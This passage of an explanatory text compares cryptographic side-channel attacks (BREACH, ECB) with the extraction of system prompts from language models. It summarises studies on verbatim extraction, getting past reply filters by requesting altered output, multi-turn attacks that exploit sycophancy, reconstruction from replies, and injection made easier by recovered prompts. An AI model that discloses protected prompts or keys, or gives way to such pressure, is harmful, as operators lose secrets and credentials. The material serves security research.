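The test in BREACH is less reliable than the one in ECB mode. DEFLATE also gives common characters shorter codes, so a wrong but common character can save as much space as the right one. Gluck and colleagues corrected for this by comparing pairs of requests that contained the same characters in a different order.

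Block ciphers also make the attack harder, because padding the page to whole blocks usually hides a one-byte saving. The attacker can get round this by adding filler until one more byte would produce a new block. This is the same alignment technique, applied to the length of the page instead of the position of the secret.

The order of the secret and the attacker's text matters much less in compression attacks than in attacks on ECB mode, which fail if the attacker's text follows the secret. On the page that Gluck and colleagues printed, the guess comes before the token. Palacios, Fariña Fernández-Portillo and colleagues (2022), in *HTB*, rebuilt the attack with a page where the token comes first, and it still worked, because DEFLATE shortens whichever copy comes second.

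### Removing compression, or moving the secret away from it

In 2012, Duong and Rizzo used compression to steal cookies in an attack called CRIME. It relied on a compression feature of TLS, which few sites needed, and browser makers turned it off. A year later, when many people considered the problem solved, Gluck and colleagues found the same signal in the compression of web pages, a separate feature that sites were much less willing to give up.

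Turning off page compression stops BREACH completely, but pages become several times larger. Alawatugoda and colleagues found that ordinary compression shrank the source code of the ten most visited websites by a factor of 5.42 on average.

A site can keep most of this saving if it compresses secrets separately from text that users control. In the scheme that Alawatugoda and colleagues studied, a filter takes the secrets out of the page, and the server compresses the rest before encrypting both parts together. An attacker's guess then has no secret to match in the compressed part. In their test, the filter removed every value in a form field, and the average compression factor fell only from 5.42 to 5.20.

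They also proved that this scheme keeps the cookie safe in the two-cookie game if the filter finds every secret, which is difficult in practice. A random token in a form field is easy to recognise, but a name or an email address in the middle of a page is not, and BREACH can work against those too.

Alawatugoda and colleagues tested another method, in which the compressor uses a fixed list of common strings and ignores repetition within the page. This method doesn't require identifying the secrets, but it shrank the pages by a factor of only 1.55. Its guarantee is also weaker. An attacker can't recover all of a sufficiently random cookie, but may learn something about it if part of the cookie is on the list.

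### Masking the secret

BREACH works only if the token stays the same from one request to the next. A site could issue a new token every time, but Gluck and colleagues considered this impractical in most cases. Instead, they recommended a method by Tom Berson that keeps the token and changes how it appears on the page. For each request, the server generates a random string P as long as the secret S, and writes

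P ‖ (P ⊕ S)

To recover S, the recipient combines the two halves, and P cancels out. If S were the four bits 1011, two successive pages might contain:

| Random P | P ⊕ S | Text on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 1101 | 01101101 |
| 1100 | 0111 | 11000111 |

Each half is random on its own. Even if the attacker's guess matches part of one page, the next page contains a different string, so the attacker can't build up the token across requests.

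Masking works against BREACH because the attacker sees only the length of an encrypted page. Anyone who can read the page can recover the secret, since both halves are there. The server also has to identify which strings to mask, and the browser has to be able to use them in masked form. A token works well because only the server needs to unmask it, but a masked email address would look like gibberish to the user.

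Masking doubles the length of the secret and makes it impossible to compress. A random token barely compresses anyway, so masking one adds only a few dozen characters to the page.

Gluck and colleagues also suggested requiring a valid token in every request to a page that repeats the user's input. An attacker who didn't know the token could then no longer make the victim's browser send useful guesses. Many sites would have needed substantial changes because they had never protected requests that only display something.

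### Random lengths and the averaging argument

A site could also leave the secret and the compression unchanged and add a random number of bytes to each page. These larger random differences would hide a one-byte difference only until the attacker repeats each request and averages the sizes.

Suppose that the server adds between 0 and 10 bytes, with all 11 values equally likely. The variance of the added length is

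(11² − 1) / 12 = 10

so its standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16 bytes. A one-byte saving is less than a third of this, and a single pair of pages says almost nothing about whether a guess is right.

The average of N pages varies less, with a standard error of 3.16/√N. The attacker compares two averages, one for requests in which a correct guess would save a byte and one for control requests in which it would not. Both contain random error, so the standard error of the difference is

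√(10/N + 10/N) = √(20/N)

For one byte to equal three standard errors, √(20/N) has to be 1/3, which gives N = 180.

| Repeats of each request | Standard error of the difference | One byte, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.47 bytes | 0.22 |
| 45 | 0.67 bytes | 1.5 |
| 180 | 0.33 bytes | 3 |
| 720 | 0.17 bytes | 6 |

Gluck and colleagues used this argument to dismiss random lengths as a defence. They wrote that the measure slows the attack "only slightly" and does not make it infeasible. Prado, Harris and Gluck's website about the attack, *SSL, Gone in 30 Seconds* (2013), ranks the defences by effectiveness and puts random lengths second to last, ahead of only rate limits.

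Palacios and colleagues judged the same kind of defence more favourably. Their method, Heal-the-BREACH, adds a meaningless file name of random length to each compressed page, making the page 1 to 10 bytes longer. They calculated that an attacker would have to repeat every request 508 times, and summarised this as 500 times more traffic.

Their padding is slightly less variable than in the example above, with a standard deviation of 2.87 bytes, so the higher figure comes from a stricter test. They required each average to be within a quarter of a byte of its true value with 95% confidence:

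1.96 × 2.87 / √N = 0.25

This gives N ≈ 508. Under the three-standard-error rule, the same padding would require only about 149 repeats.

An attacker has some reason to use the stricter test. If the attacker accepts a guess when the two averages differ by more than half a byte, a wrong guess passes about 7% of the time with 180 repeats and padding of 0 to 10 bytes. Each character of the token has 15 wrong values, so on average about one of them passes along with the right one. With 508 repeats under Heal-the-BREACH, a wrong guess passes the same threshold about 0.3% of the time, or once or twice in the whole attack.

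Palacios and colleagues ran the attack with and without the defence. The original attack program failed completely against the protected server, but when they changed it to repeat each request 508 times, it recovered the same token. One wrong character passed the test, but the program detected the conflict and resolved it.

| | No defence | Heal-the-BREACH |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,216 | 633,984 |
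| Time | 1 minute 45 seconds | 16 hours 19 minutes |
| Token recovered | yes | yes, after changing the program |

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an effective defence. Gluck and colleagues judged a defence by whether an attacker could still succeed. Palacios and colleagues argued that 1,216 requests could pass for normal traffic, but more than 600,000 are obviously an attack, which standard monitoring tools can detect and block. On this view, the random lengths make the attack conspicuous and the monitoring stops it. Prado, Harris and Gluck now call Heal-the-BREACH "very effective" on their website, although their ranking there still has random lengths near the bottom.

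More padding slows the attack considerably. The number of repeats grows with the square of the padding range, while the extra traffic grows only in proportion to it. Adding up to 10 bytes makes a typical page in the experiment about 0.3% longer. Adding up to 100 bytes would make it about 3% longer and require about 50,000 repeats of each request. At the experiment's speed, the attack would then take more than two months. Guessing the whole token at once would still be far harder, because there are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possibilities.

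A rate limit also multiplies the time an attack takes. At one request per second, the attack on the unprotected server would take 20 minutes, and the attack on Heal-the-BREACH a little over a week. As the three-second delay on Tenex showed, a limit that seems strict for a human user may do little to stop an attack that needs only a thousand requests.

### Three classes of defence

These defences differ in what an attacker could achieve with unlimited time and requests. Some remove the signal, some change or move the secret so that the signal no longer depends on it, and others only increase the time or number of requests needed to read the signal.

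| Class | Examples | With unlimited requests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signal | unpredictable IVs, checking authentication before padding, turning off compression | that signal reveals nothing |
| Change or move the secret | a new token for each request, masking, separate compression | the signal remains, but repeated guesses no longer reveal the secret |
| Raise the cost | random lengths, rate limits, delays | the attacker eventually recovers the secret |

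A defence that removes one signal leaves the others. Unpredictable IVs ended the equality test on ciphertext blocks, but attackers could still use padding errors and compressed lengths. Turning off TLS compression ended CRIME but not BREACH. A security proof has the same limit, since it covers only the observations included in its attacker model.

Changing or moving the secret can work even when the owner can't remove the signal, but the owner has to know where the secret is. Similarly, servers that run language models can separate users with cache salts, which stop one user's requests from reusing computation stored for another.

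Slowing the attack can be enough if the secret expires before the attack finishes. With Heal-the-BREACH, an attacker needed more than 16 hours to recover the token. If the site replaced the token every eight hours, the attacker would have about half of its characters when it expired, and would have to start again with the next one. Without the random lengths, the site would have to replace the token more often than every two minutes.

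## How do system prompts leak through what a model writes?

A chatbot replies in readable text, so a reply can disclose the system prompt directly, with no ciphertext to compare. In verbatim extraction, a user gets the model to write out all or most of its system prompt word for word. In reconstruction from behaviour, the model never repeats the prompt, and someone infers what it says from ordinary replies.

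Verbatim extraction requires an application that accepts free text, not just a choice of preset questions, and shows the user what the model wrote. An operator who watches incoming messages may notice the attempt. Reconstruction works with replies to ordinary customer questions, and sometimes with replies that other people have published, so the operator may see nothing unusual. Neither method requires access to the model's internals or token probabilities.

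### Verbatim extraction when the answer is known

In 2023, a Twitter user posted what appeared to be the hidden prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and GitHub's Copilot Chat, but outsiders had no originals to compare them with. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, avoided this problem by using secret prompts they already knew. They tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of the open models Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. The prompts came from collections of 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 role descriptions similar to real products' system prompts. For most models, they made 105 attempts per prompt and kept the most promising result. On GPT-4, this cost less than a dollar per prompt.

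They scored each result in two ways. An exact match had to contain every sentence of the prompt word for word. This rejects a text over a single capital letter, so they also counted approximate matches, using the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If p is the prompt and g the recovered text, an approximate match requires

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

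where LCS stands for that longest common series and the bars for length in tokens. At least 90% of the prompt's tokens must therefore turn up in the right order.

Averaged over the three collections, approximate matches ranged from 67.9% of prompts on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95.2% on Llama-2-chat-70B. Exact matches ranged from 42.5% to 74.1%. On GPT-4, 63.3% of the prompts were extracted exactly and 86.0% approximately. None of these models had been instructed to keep the prompt secret, so the figures describe models without protection. Some, including GPT-4, received the system prompt and the user's text in separately marked sections, but their prompts still leaked.

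### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A language model can also write a convincing system prompt that isn't its own. In the attack on ECB mode, a matching ciphertext block proves that a guess is right, but an outsider who gets a chatbot to output what looks like its system prompt has no equivalent proof that the text is real.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito compared repeated attempts to tell real prompts from invented ones, since a real prompt should come back much the same each time while the details of an invented one should vary. They trained a small model on 16,000 recovered texts to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given the other texts from the same target. Texts with an estimate above 90% were genuine matches more than nine times out of ten on five of the six models for which they show results, and about eight times out of ten on Alpaca-7B.

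When repeated extractions agree, the model probably didn't invent the text at random, but the text may still be incomplete, or the model may have made the same mistake every time. Several attempts on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet produced the same text, which lacked three sentences of the version then publicly available and contained one that was not in it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito thought the prompt had probably changed in the meantime, but could not confirm this. When a company publishes its prompt, researchers can compare the recovered text with it directly. *Just Ask* (2026) reports a semantic similarity of 0.89 between a prompt recovered from xAI's Grok and the official one.

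### Why a filter on replies was not enough

An operator knows the system prompt and can check every reply against it before the user sees it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a strict version of this check, which returned an empty reply whenever the model's text shared five consecutive words with the prompt. Their original extraction method failed completely against it on all three models they tried, including GPT-4.

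They next asked the model to write the prompt in an altered form that they could convert back. The table gives the average share of prompts they approximately recovered.

| Model | No filter | Filter, with altered output |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

The filter matches only one form of the text, but a capable model can express the same content in many forms. Alpaca-7B resisted mainly because it was too weak to alter the text. Such a filter therefore protects the better models least, and no list of blocked forms would be complete.

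### Extraction from current models and live applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms that included OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. Of these, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81.0% to 93.5%. Because the original prompts were hidden, Yang and colleagues asked developers to confirm the leaked text where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten repetitions and two researchers agreed that it was genuine.

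In about 52% of the leaking applications, the prompt included instructions not to disclose it. Such instructions therefore often fail, but measuring how much they help would require knowing what share of the applications that did not leak also had them. Every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked, and 1.6% contained credentials such as access keys. The developer of one travel planner had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted it could use the service at the developer's expense.

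Applications often run on older or cheaper models, so these rates are weak evidence about the best ones. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, compared models directly. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, with strict instructions to protect it, and had an AI agent with a human supervisor try to obtain it from the 363 models that the OpenRouter service listed in early October 2026. Of these, 296 wrote out the complete code, 50 did not, and 17 could not be tested, for example because they produce only audio.

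The 50 models that did not reveal the code include Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. About 2,700 further conversations with the last 51 models yielded only one more code. The strongest recent models therefore resist requests that worked on most of the others, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Serpa and colleagues caution that another method might succeed where these attempts failed. Their test also covered only one marked secret in a short prompt, and a model that withholds a code it was told to protect might still disclose the instructions around it.

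### Reconstruction from ordinary replies

A model that refuses every request for its system prompt still has to follow that prompt, which affects its replies. A cooking assistant's purpose is clear from its answers, and a long series of them may also reveal its tone, the topics it covers most and some of its rules. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a separate model, output2prompt, to infer the prompt from a model's replies.

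To train output2prompt on system prompts, its developers generated 25,000 examples from the names and descriptions of real chatbots. Each example paired a prompt with 64 short outputs that GPT-3.5 had produced under it in response to ordinary questions. The trained model then estimated the prompt behind a new set of outputs.

They compared guesses with originals mainly by cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for the two texts,

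cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which they report multiplied by 100. They also used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words in the guess occur in the original.

| System prompts | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, like the training examples | 98.1 | 36.8 |
| Real, from the GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 |

The guesses come close to the originals in meaning but share little of their wording, especially for the real prompts, so a cosine similarity of 98.1 doesn't mean that 98.1% of the prompt was recovered. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov also tested synthetic prompts that averaged 433 tokens. The guesses averaged 204, so they could contain at most about 47% of the original text, yet their cosine similarity was 97.4. On a separate collection of mostly short user prompts, output2prompt reproduced the exact text 21.1% of the time when it worked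 from a chat model's replies.

A version of a prompt can score high on similarity even when it reverses the meaning. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to look up a user's calendar and summarise the coming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse each of these steps scores 96.72 out of 100 on BERTScore, another common similarity measure, while a correct version with different wording and formatting scores only 86.53.

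Collecting more replies doesn't close the gap between the reconstructed prompt and the original. In the experiment with user prompts, raising the number of outputs from 64 to 256 increased BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7, and cosine similarity fell slightly. Some parts of a prompt may leave no trace in ordinary replies. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a prompt that makes the model a historian until the user enters a certain keyword and a technology forecaster after that, so anyone who doesn't know the keyword will see only the historian. They acknowledge that their method may also fail to recover the exact wording of examples in a prompt.

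Someone who wants to copy a chatbot may not need the exact wording of its system prompt. GPT-4o judged that 99.0% of the guesses for synthetic prompts and 65.5% of those for real ones were likely to produce outputs similar to those of the originals. Exact wording does matter for a credential such as an access key, which is useless if it is only nearly correct.

### Agents that show only their actions

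Many newer services don't show users everything the model writes. An agent that operates a phone or a browser turns the model's text into clicks and keystrokes, and its system prompt may contain long descriptions of tools and procedures. In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported how well such prompts can be recovered. They tested six agents, as well as a chatbot that they gave 150 system prompts, from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens long. The chatbot and agents all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

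They used two main measures of success. Structural keyword matching gives the percentage of the prompt's important terms, such as the names of tools and rules, that appear in the recovered text. Sentence similarity compares the overall meaning of the prompt and the recovered text, much as cosine similarity does for output2prompt. On the chatbot, their own method averaged 30.89 for keywords and 75.07 for similarity. Results for the agents varied widely.

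| Agent | Platform | Keywords | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | phone | 76.92 | 82.49 |
| AppAgent | phone | 33.33 | 82.50 |
| BrowserUse | web | 26.67 | 86.19 |
| SeeAct | web | 4.00 | 77.98 |
| Agent-S | PC | 34.62 | 86.80 |
| UFO | PC | 17.07 | 79.32 |

The similarity scores all lie within nine points of each other, while the keyword scores run from 4 to 77. For SeeAct, the recovered text was about the right subject but missed nearly all the specific terms, which Li and colleagues attribute to that agent's very long tool descriptions. The keyword measure, however, doesn't penalise additions. In one printed example, a recovered prompt for a warehouse bot scored 100 for keywords even though it listed duties, such as quality control and regulatory compliance, that were not in the original.

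Li and colleagues also ran output2prompt on the chatbot. It averaged 0.34 for keywords and 41.01 for similarity, far below what Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov had found two years earlier. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the measures were different and many of the new prompts were longer and more technical than the ones output2prompt had learned from. Still, inferring a prompt from ordinary replies seems much harder when the prompt resembles a program more than a description of a character.

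In a separate comparison on the chatbot, Li and colleagues tested a simple defence, an instruction to ignore requests for the system prompt. It cut their method's keyword score by about 71%, from 49.90 to 14.60, but cut similarity by only about 11%, from 81.41 to 72.64. The keyword score is the better guide here. With the defence in place, the crudest method in the comparison recovered almost no keywords (2.67) but still scored 49.42 for similarity, so much of that score must come from knowing roughly what the chatbot is for.

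The defence is probably weaker than it appeared in the test, because Li and colleagues had not designed their method to get around it. They also didn't try the defence on the agents.

A recovered prompt may make other attacks easier. When Li and colleagues tried to make the chatbot obey a planted instruction, they succeeded 13.33% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.67% with one. Part of this gain may come from the wording of the planted instruction, which also differed between the two cases. Even with output2prompt's guesses, which contained almost none of the right keywords, the attack succeeded 40.67% of the time.

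### What accumulates, and what arrives all at once

In verbatim extraction, a single message can make the service generate every token of the system prompt, and the user doesn't have to guess any token or test whether a guess was right. The process can still look like the byte-at-a-time attack because a language model writes one token at a time.

The code in the test by Serpa and colleagues had 16 characters, each a digit or an uppercase or lowercase letter, which gives 62¹⁶, or about 4.8 × 10²⁸, possible codes. An attacker who could test one character at a time would need at most 62 × 16 = 992 guesses, but the agent made none. It obtained the code from 300 models, including four released after the main test began. At least 272 of the 300 wrote all 16 characters in reply to a single message.

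Whether a reply will disclose the prompt may be largely settled before its first word appears. Yang and colleagues examined three small open models whose system prompts included an instruction not to disclose them. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. In successful extractions, the protective instruction tended to receive less attention, relative to the user's request, from the first token of the reply. This is a correlation in models much weaker than today's best, but it fits the other results, and a model that has begun to repeat its prompt tends to repeat the rest.

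Longer conversations can make a model more likely to start revealing its system prompt. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, found that the average success rate across ten models rose from 17.7% to 86.2% when extraction attempts ran over several turns. The attempts exploited sycophancy, models' tendency to go along with what a user seems to want. The earlier turns made the model more likely to disclose the prompt, even though they didn't have to contain any of the prompt's tokens.

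In other cases, information builds up across replies. The method of Li and colleagues keeps a draft of the whole prompt and revises it as replies come in, and output2prompt combines 64 outputs into one guess. Both gather the prompt's meaning piece by piece. One reply may show that a bot handles stock levels, and another that it reorders goods when they run low. These facts can arrive in any order, and each can be roughly right while its wording remains unknown. But in the ECB attack, the attacker has to know the preceding bytes exactly before testing the next.

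Short numbers are an exception. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. But their replies to unrelated, harmless tasks differed slightly depending on the number, and a separate model trained on such replies could infer the number's digits. It recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6.

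The leak probably occurs because a model avoids writing the value it has been told to protect, which leaves a detectable gap in its output. Longer secrecy instructions made the leak worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, the trained model correctly inferred 64.3% of digits under a detailed confidentiality policy, but only 5.4% under a one-line instruction. Guessing would be expected to get 10% right.

Fairoze and colleagues came closest to a byte-at-a-time attack when they chose each task based on the digits already inferred. Compared with fixed tasks, this raised the recovery of four-digit numbers from 44% to 82% on Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method also requires training on the particular model and knowing the length of the secret. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing useful about numbers of four digits or more.

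Accuracy falls quickly as the secret gets longer. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of digits correct, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If errors in different digits were independent, all eight would be right about once in 1,250 numbers.

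## Does the alignment logic work on a model's output?

Fairoze and colleagues had to train a separate model to infer a few digits from a chatbot's replies. An attacker on the ECB cookie only has to check whether two blocks are the same. That check works because the cookie system meets all five conditions, while a chatbot that shows users only text normally meets just the first two.

| Condition | Cookie in ECB mode | Chatbot's written replies |
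|---|---|---|
| Fixed secret | yes | usually |
| Repeatable queries | yes | usually, within rate limits |
| Boundary the attacker can shift | yes | no |
| Exact equality test | yes | no |
| Few values per unit | 256 per byte | about 150,000 per token |

### A fixed secret and repeated queries

An operator normally uses the same system prompt for every conversation, though small parts can vary. The Claude 3 prompt that Zhang and colleagues recovered, for example, gave the current date, so it changed daily. Changes between requests would ruin the ECB attack, but they matter much less for prompt extraction if a single reply can contain the whole prompt.

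Users can also repeat a query, but they have to start a new conversation to give the model the same input, because the input includes any earlier messages in the conversation. Services charge for use and limit how often users can send queries, so *Just Ask* allowed only 20 attempts per model, fewer than an ECB attacker usually needs to recover a single byte.

### The system prompt stays where it is

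In a chatbot, the user's text comes after the secret and so can't move it, however long the message is.

Even if an attacker could move the prompt, it would not help much, because the model doesn't process its input in separate blocks. Each token of its reply depends on the entire system prompt. An attacker who knew the first 99 tokens still couldn't write a message that made the reply depend on the 100th alone. Caches shared between users may be an exception, because they match requests by their opening tokens.

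Putting the secret before the attacker's input would have protected most of the cookie. Chatbots already put the system prompt before the user's message, but this doesn't protect the prompt, because a model can write out any part of its input.

*PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called incremental search to prepare messages that make an application reveal its system prompt. Like byte-at-a-time decryption, the search proceeds in steps, and its target grows by 30 or 50 tokens at a time. But the target consists of sample prompts that the attackers already have, so the search never tests an isolated token of the real secret.

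When a real application receives the finished messages, it returns the prompt as a whole, as in other verbatim extraction. Hui and colleagues tried four messages on each of 50 applications on Poe, all with public prompts so they could check the results. They recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, apart from punctuation. The prompts averaged about 97 tokens, so an attack that tested one token per message would have needed far more than four messages.

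### Replies do not provide an exact test

Under one key, two ECB ciphertext blocks are equal exactly when their plaintext blocks are equal. A chatbot's replies don't provide the same test, because the same input can produce different replies and different prompts can produce the same reply.

Replies to the same input vary mainly because the software draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the reply should be the same every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test of the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. The same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent 1,000 times, produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102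 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

This happens because computers round these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and how many it handles at once affects the order of its additions, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change replies.

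Thinking Machines modified the software to keep the order of additions constant, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds instead of 26, so operators have a reason not to use it.

The ECB test would not work on a chatbot even if the chatbot always gave the same reply to the same input. Many different system prompts lead to the same answer to a simple question, so two identical replies don't prove that the system prompts were identical.

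An outsider who has obtained a plausible prompt similarly has trouble confirming it. Zhang and colleagues write that for most commercial systems it is "generally impossible to verify" an extraction, and Hui and colleagues say that an attacker on a real system would not know when the attack had succeeded. *Just Ask* instead counts an extraction as successful if different attempts agree, with an average similarity of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the same. In one case where it could compare a recovered prompt with text taken from the software itself, the similarity was 0.94, but the wording differed. Agreement between attempts can therefore be good evidence of what a prompt means, but it doesn't establish the exact words.

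Random sampling also damages the wording more than the meaning. When Hui and colleagues attacked Llama 2, an open model from 2023, they recovered 97.1% of prompts exactly with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence as a whole, and 55.7% with random sampling. Average similarity in meaning fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.81.

### Tokens have more possible values than bytes

A byte has 256 possible values, whereas a language model's vocabulary may contain about 150,000 tokens. If a chatbot did provide an exact test for one token at a time, and all tokens were equally likely, finding one would take about 75,000 guesses on average. An ECB attacker finds four bytes, about the length of a token of English text, in about 512 guesses. The token would take roughly 150 times as many because the attacker has to guess all its characters together.

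In ordinary sentences, the preceding words often leave only a few plausible next tokens, so the real number of guesses would be much smaller. This doesn't apply to a random access key, because its earlier tokens don't help predict the next one.

The larger vocabulary would therefore only slow a token-by-token attack. The attack doesn't work on written replies because the attacker can't isolate a token or test it exactly.

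### How much one query reveals

System prompts leak through written replies without any guessing, so counting guesses is a poor way to compare the two attacks. Counting bits of information works for both. If a yes-or-no test has probability p of a yes, its answer supplies on average

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. For the first guess at a random byte, p is 1/256. A match would reveal all 8 bits but is rare, and a failure rules out only one value, so the average is about 0.037 bits. Later guesses supply more because fewer values remain. Over the whole search, the attacker gains 8 bits in about 128 guesses, or about 0.06 bits per guess.

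A written reply can supply much more than a yes or no. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits (log₂ 150,000) if all tokens are equally likely, and less otherwise. The 16-character code in the test by Serpa and colleagues contained about 95 bits, and most of the models that leaked it did so in a single message. *Just Ask* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed a 6,973-token system prompt in response to one request.

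| Observation | Information about the secret |
|---|---|
| First ECB guess at a random byte | 0.037 bits on average |
| ECB guess, averaged over the whole search | 0.06 bits |
| One token in a reply | at most 17 bits |
| The complete 16-character code | 95 bits |
| A 6,973-token prompt | at most 120,000 bits |

The last figure is far too high for real text. If each token were as hard to predict as a choice between eight equally likely options, it would carry 3 bits, and the whole prompt would carry about 21,000 bits. That is still a lot to get from one request. To recover the same text from an ECB oracle, an attacker would need about 3.6 million requests, at 128 guesses for each of about 28,000 bytes.

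Leakage through a chatbot's written replies can be much faster than the ECB attack, but it is less certain. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct 16-character code nine times out of ten and otherwise invents a random wrong one. Its reply then supplies about 85 of the code's 95 bits, about as much as 1,400 ECB guesses, but the attacker still has a 10% chance of getting a useless code.

### A lower bound on the number of queries

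Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used information in this sense to calculate how few queries an attacker could possibly need. Their formula is

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

where

- N is the number of queries.
- Z is what the attacker observes from one query, such as the text of the reply.
- T is what the attacker wants to learn, such as the hidden prompt.
- I(Z;T), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that Z supplies about T.
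- ε is the probability of failure that the attacker is willing to accept.

The definition of mutual information compares how often Z and T occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

I(Z;T) = E[log₂(p(Z,T) / (p(Z) p(T)))]

Here p is a probability and E is an average over all cases. If the reply is independent of the secret, p(Z,T) equals p(Z) p(T), so the logarithm is 0 and the reply gives no information about the secret.

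Suppose each query leaks 0.1 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure. Since log₂ 100 is about 6.64, the formula gives a minimum of 67 queries. Doubling the leakage to 0.2 bits halves the minimum to 34. At 0.1 bits per query, reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% raises the minimum only from 67 to 100.

The reasoning behind the formula resembles a budget. N queries supply at most N times the information of one query, and a standard result called Fano's inequality gives the amount someone needs to identify the right answer with a given reliability. For a secret that could be any of K equally likely strings, Kaneko and Baldwin derive

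N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T)

For the 16-character code and a 1% chance of failure, the numerator of this fraction is about 93 bits. An attacker who gained one bit per query would need at least 94 queries, but one who gained 94 bits from a single reply might need only one. The bound therefore allows for a model that writes out the whole code at once.

This second form is better for hidden text. Kaneko and Baldwin state the first for any kind of target, but it can fail when there are few possibilities. Suppose T is a single yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, and one reply settles it. The reply supplies 1 bit and one query is enough, yet for a 0.1% chance of failure the first form gives a minimum of ten. The first form is valid when K is very large, as it is for a system prompt, but its minimum is then much lower than the second form's. For the 16-character code at one bit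 per query, the first form gives a minimum of 7 queries, compared with 94 from the second.

Both forms describe the best case for an attacker, and a real attack may need far more requests. In the ECB attack, for example, each request gets a yes-or-no answer, which supplies at most one bit, so the second form gives a minimum of 158 requests to recover 20 random bytes with a 1% chance of failure. The attack actually takes about 2,560 on average, because the answer to most of its questions is very likely to be no.

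The second form also assumes that replies are independent and all leak the same amount. This suits separate requests better than a long conversation, because Agarwal and colleagues found that earlier turns can make a model much more likely to disclose its prompt. Real prompts are also not chosen from K equally likely strings, although random access keys are.

### What changes when a service discloses more

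Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relation on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. Besides system-prompt extraction, they tried jailbreaks, which get a model to produce harmful content, and relearning attacks, which recover text that a model was supposed to forget. They counted an extraction as successful if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 for overlap with the original. The set-up description lists only the OLMo and Llama models for system-prompt extraction, but the results cover all seven.

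The researchers varied what the service showed the attacker. Some services display the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and some give programmers the logits, the scores from which the software calculates token probabilities. The more the attacker could see, the fewer queries the attacks needed.

| What the attacker sees | Approximate queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 1,000 |
| Answer and logits | 100 |
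| Answer and reasoning | a few dozen |

These rough figures combine all three kinds of attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin put the saving from disclosing both logits and reasoning at only about tenfold.

The bound predicts that doubling the information per query should halve the number of queries. On a chart with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted each query to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. Attacks that didn't adapt had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra information did little to speed them up. Kaneko and Baldwin say that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but one of DeepSeek-R1's did (p = 0.039). With three kinds of attack on seven models, one such result could easily be chance.

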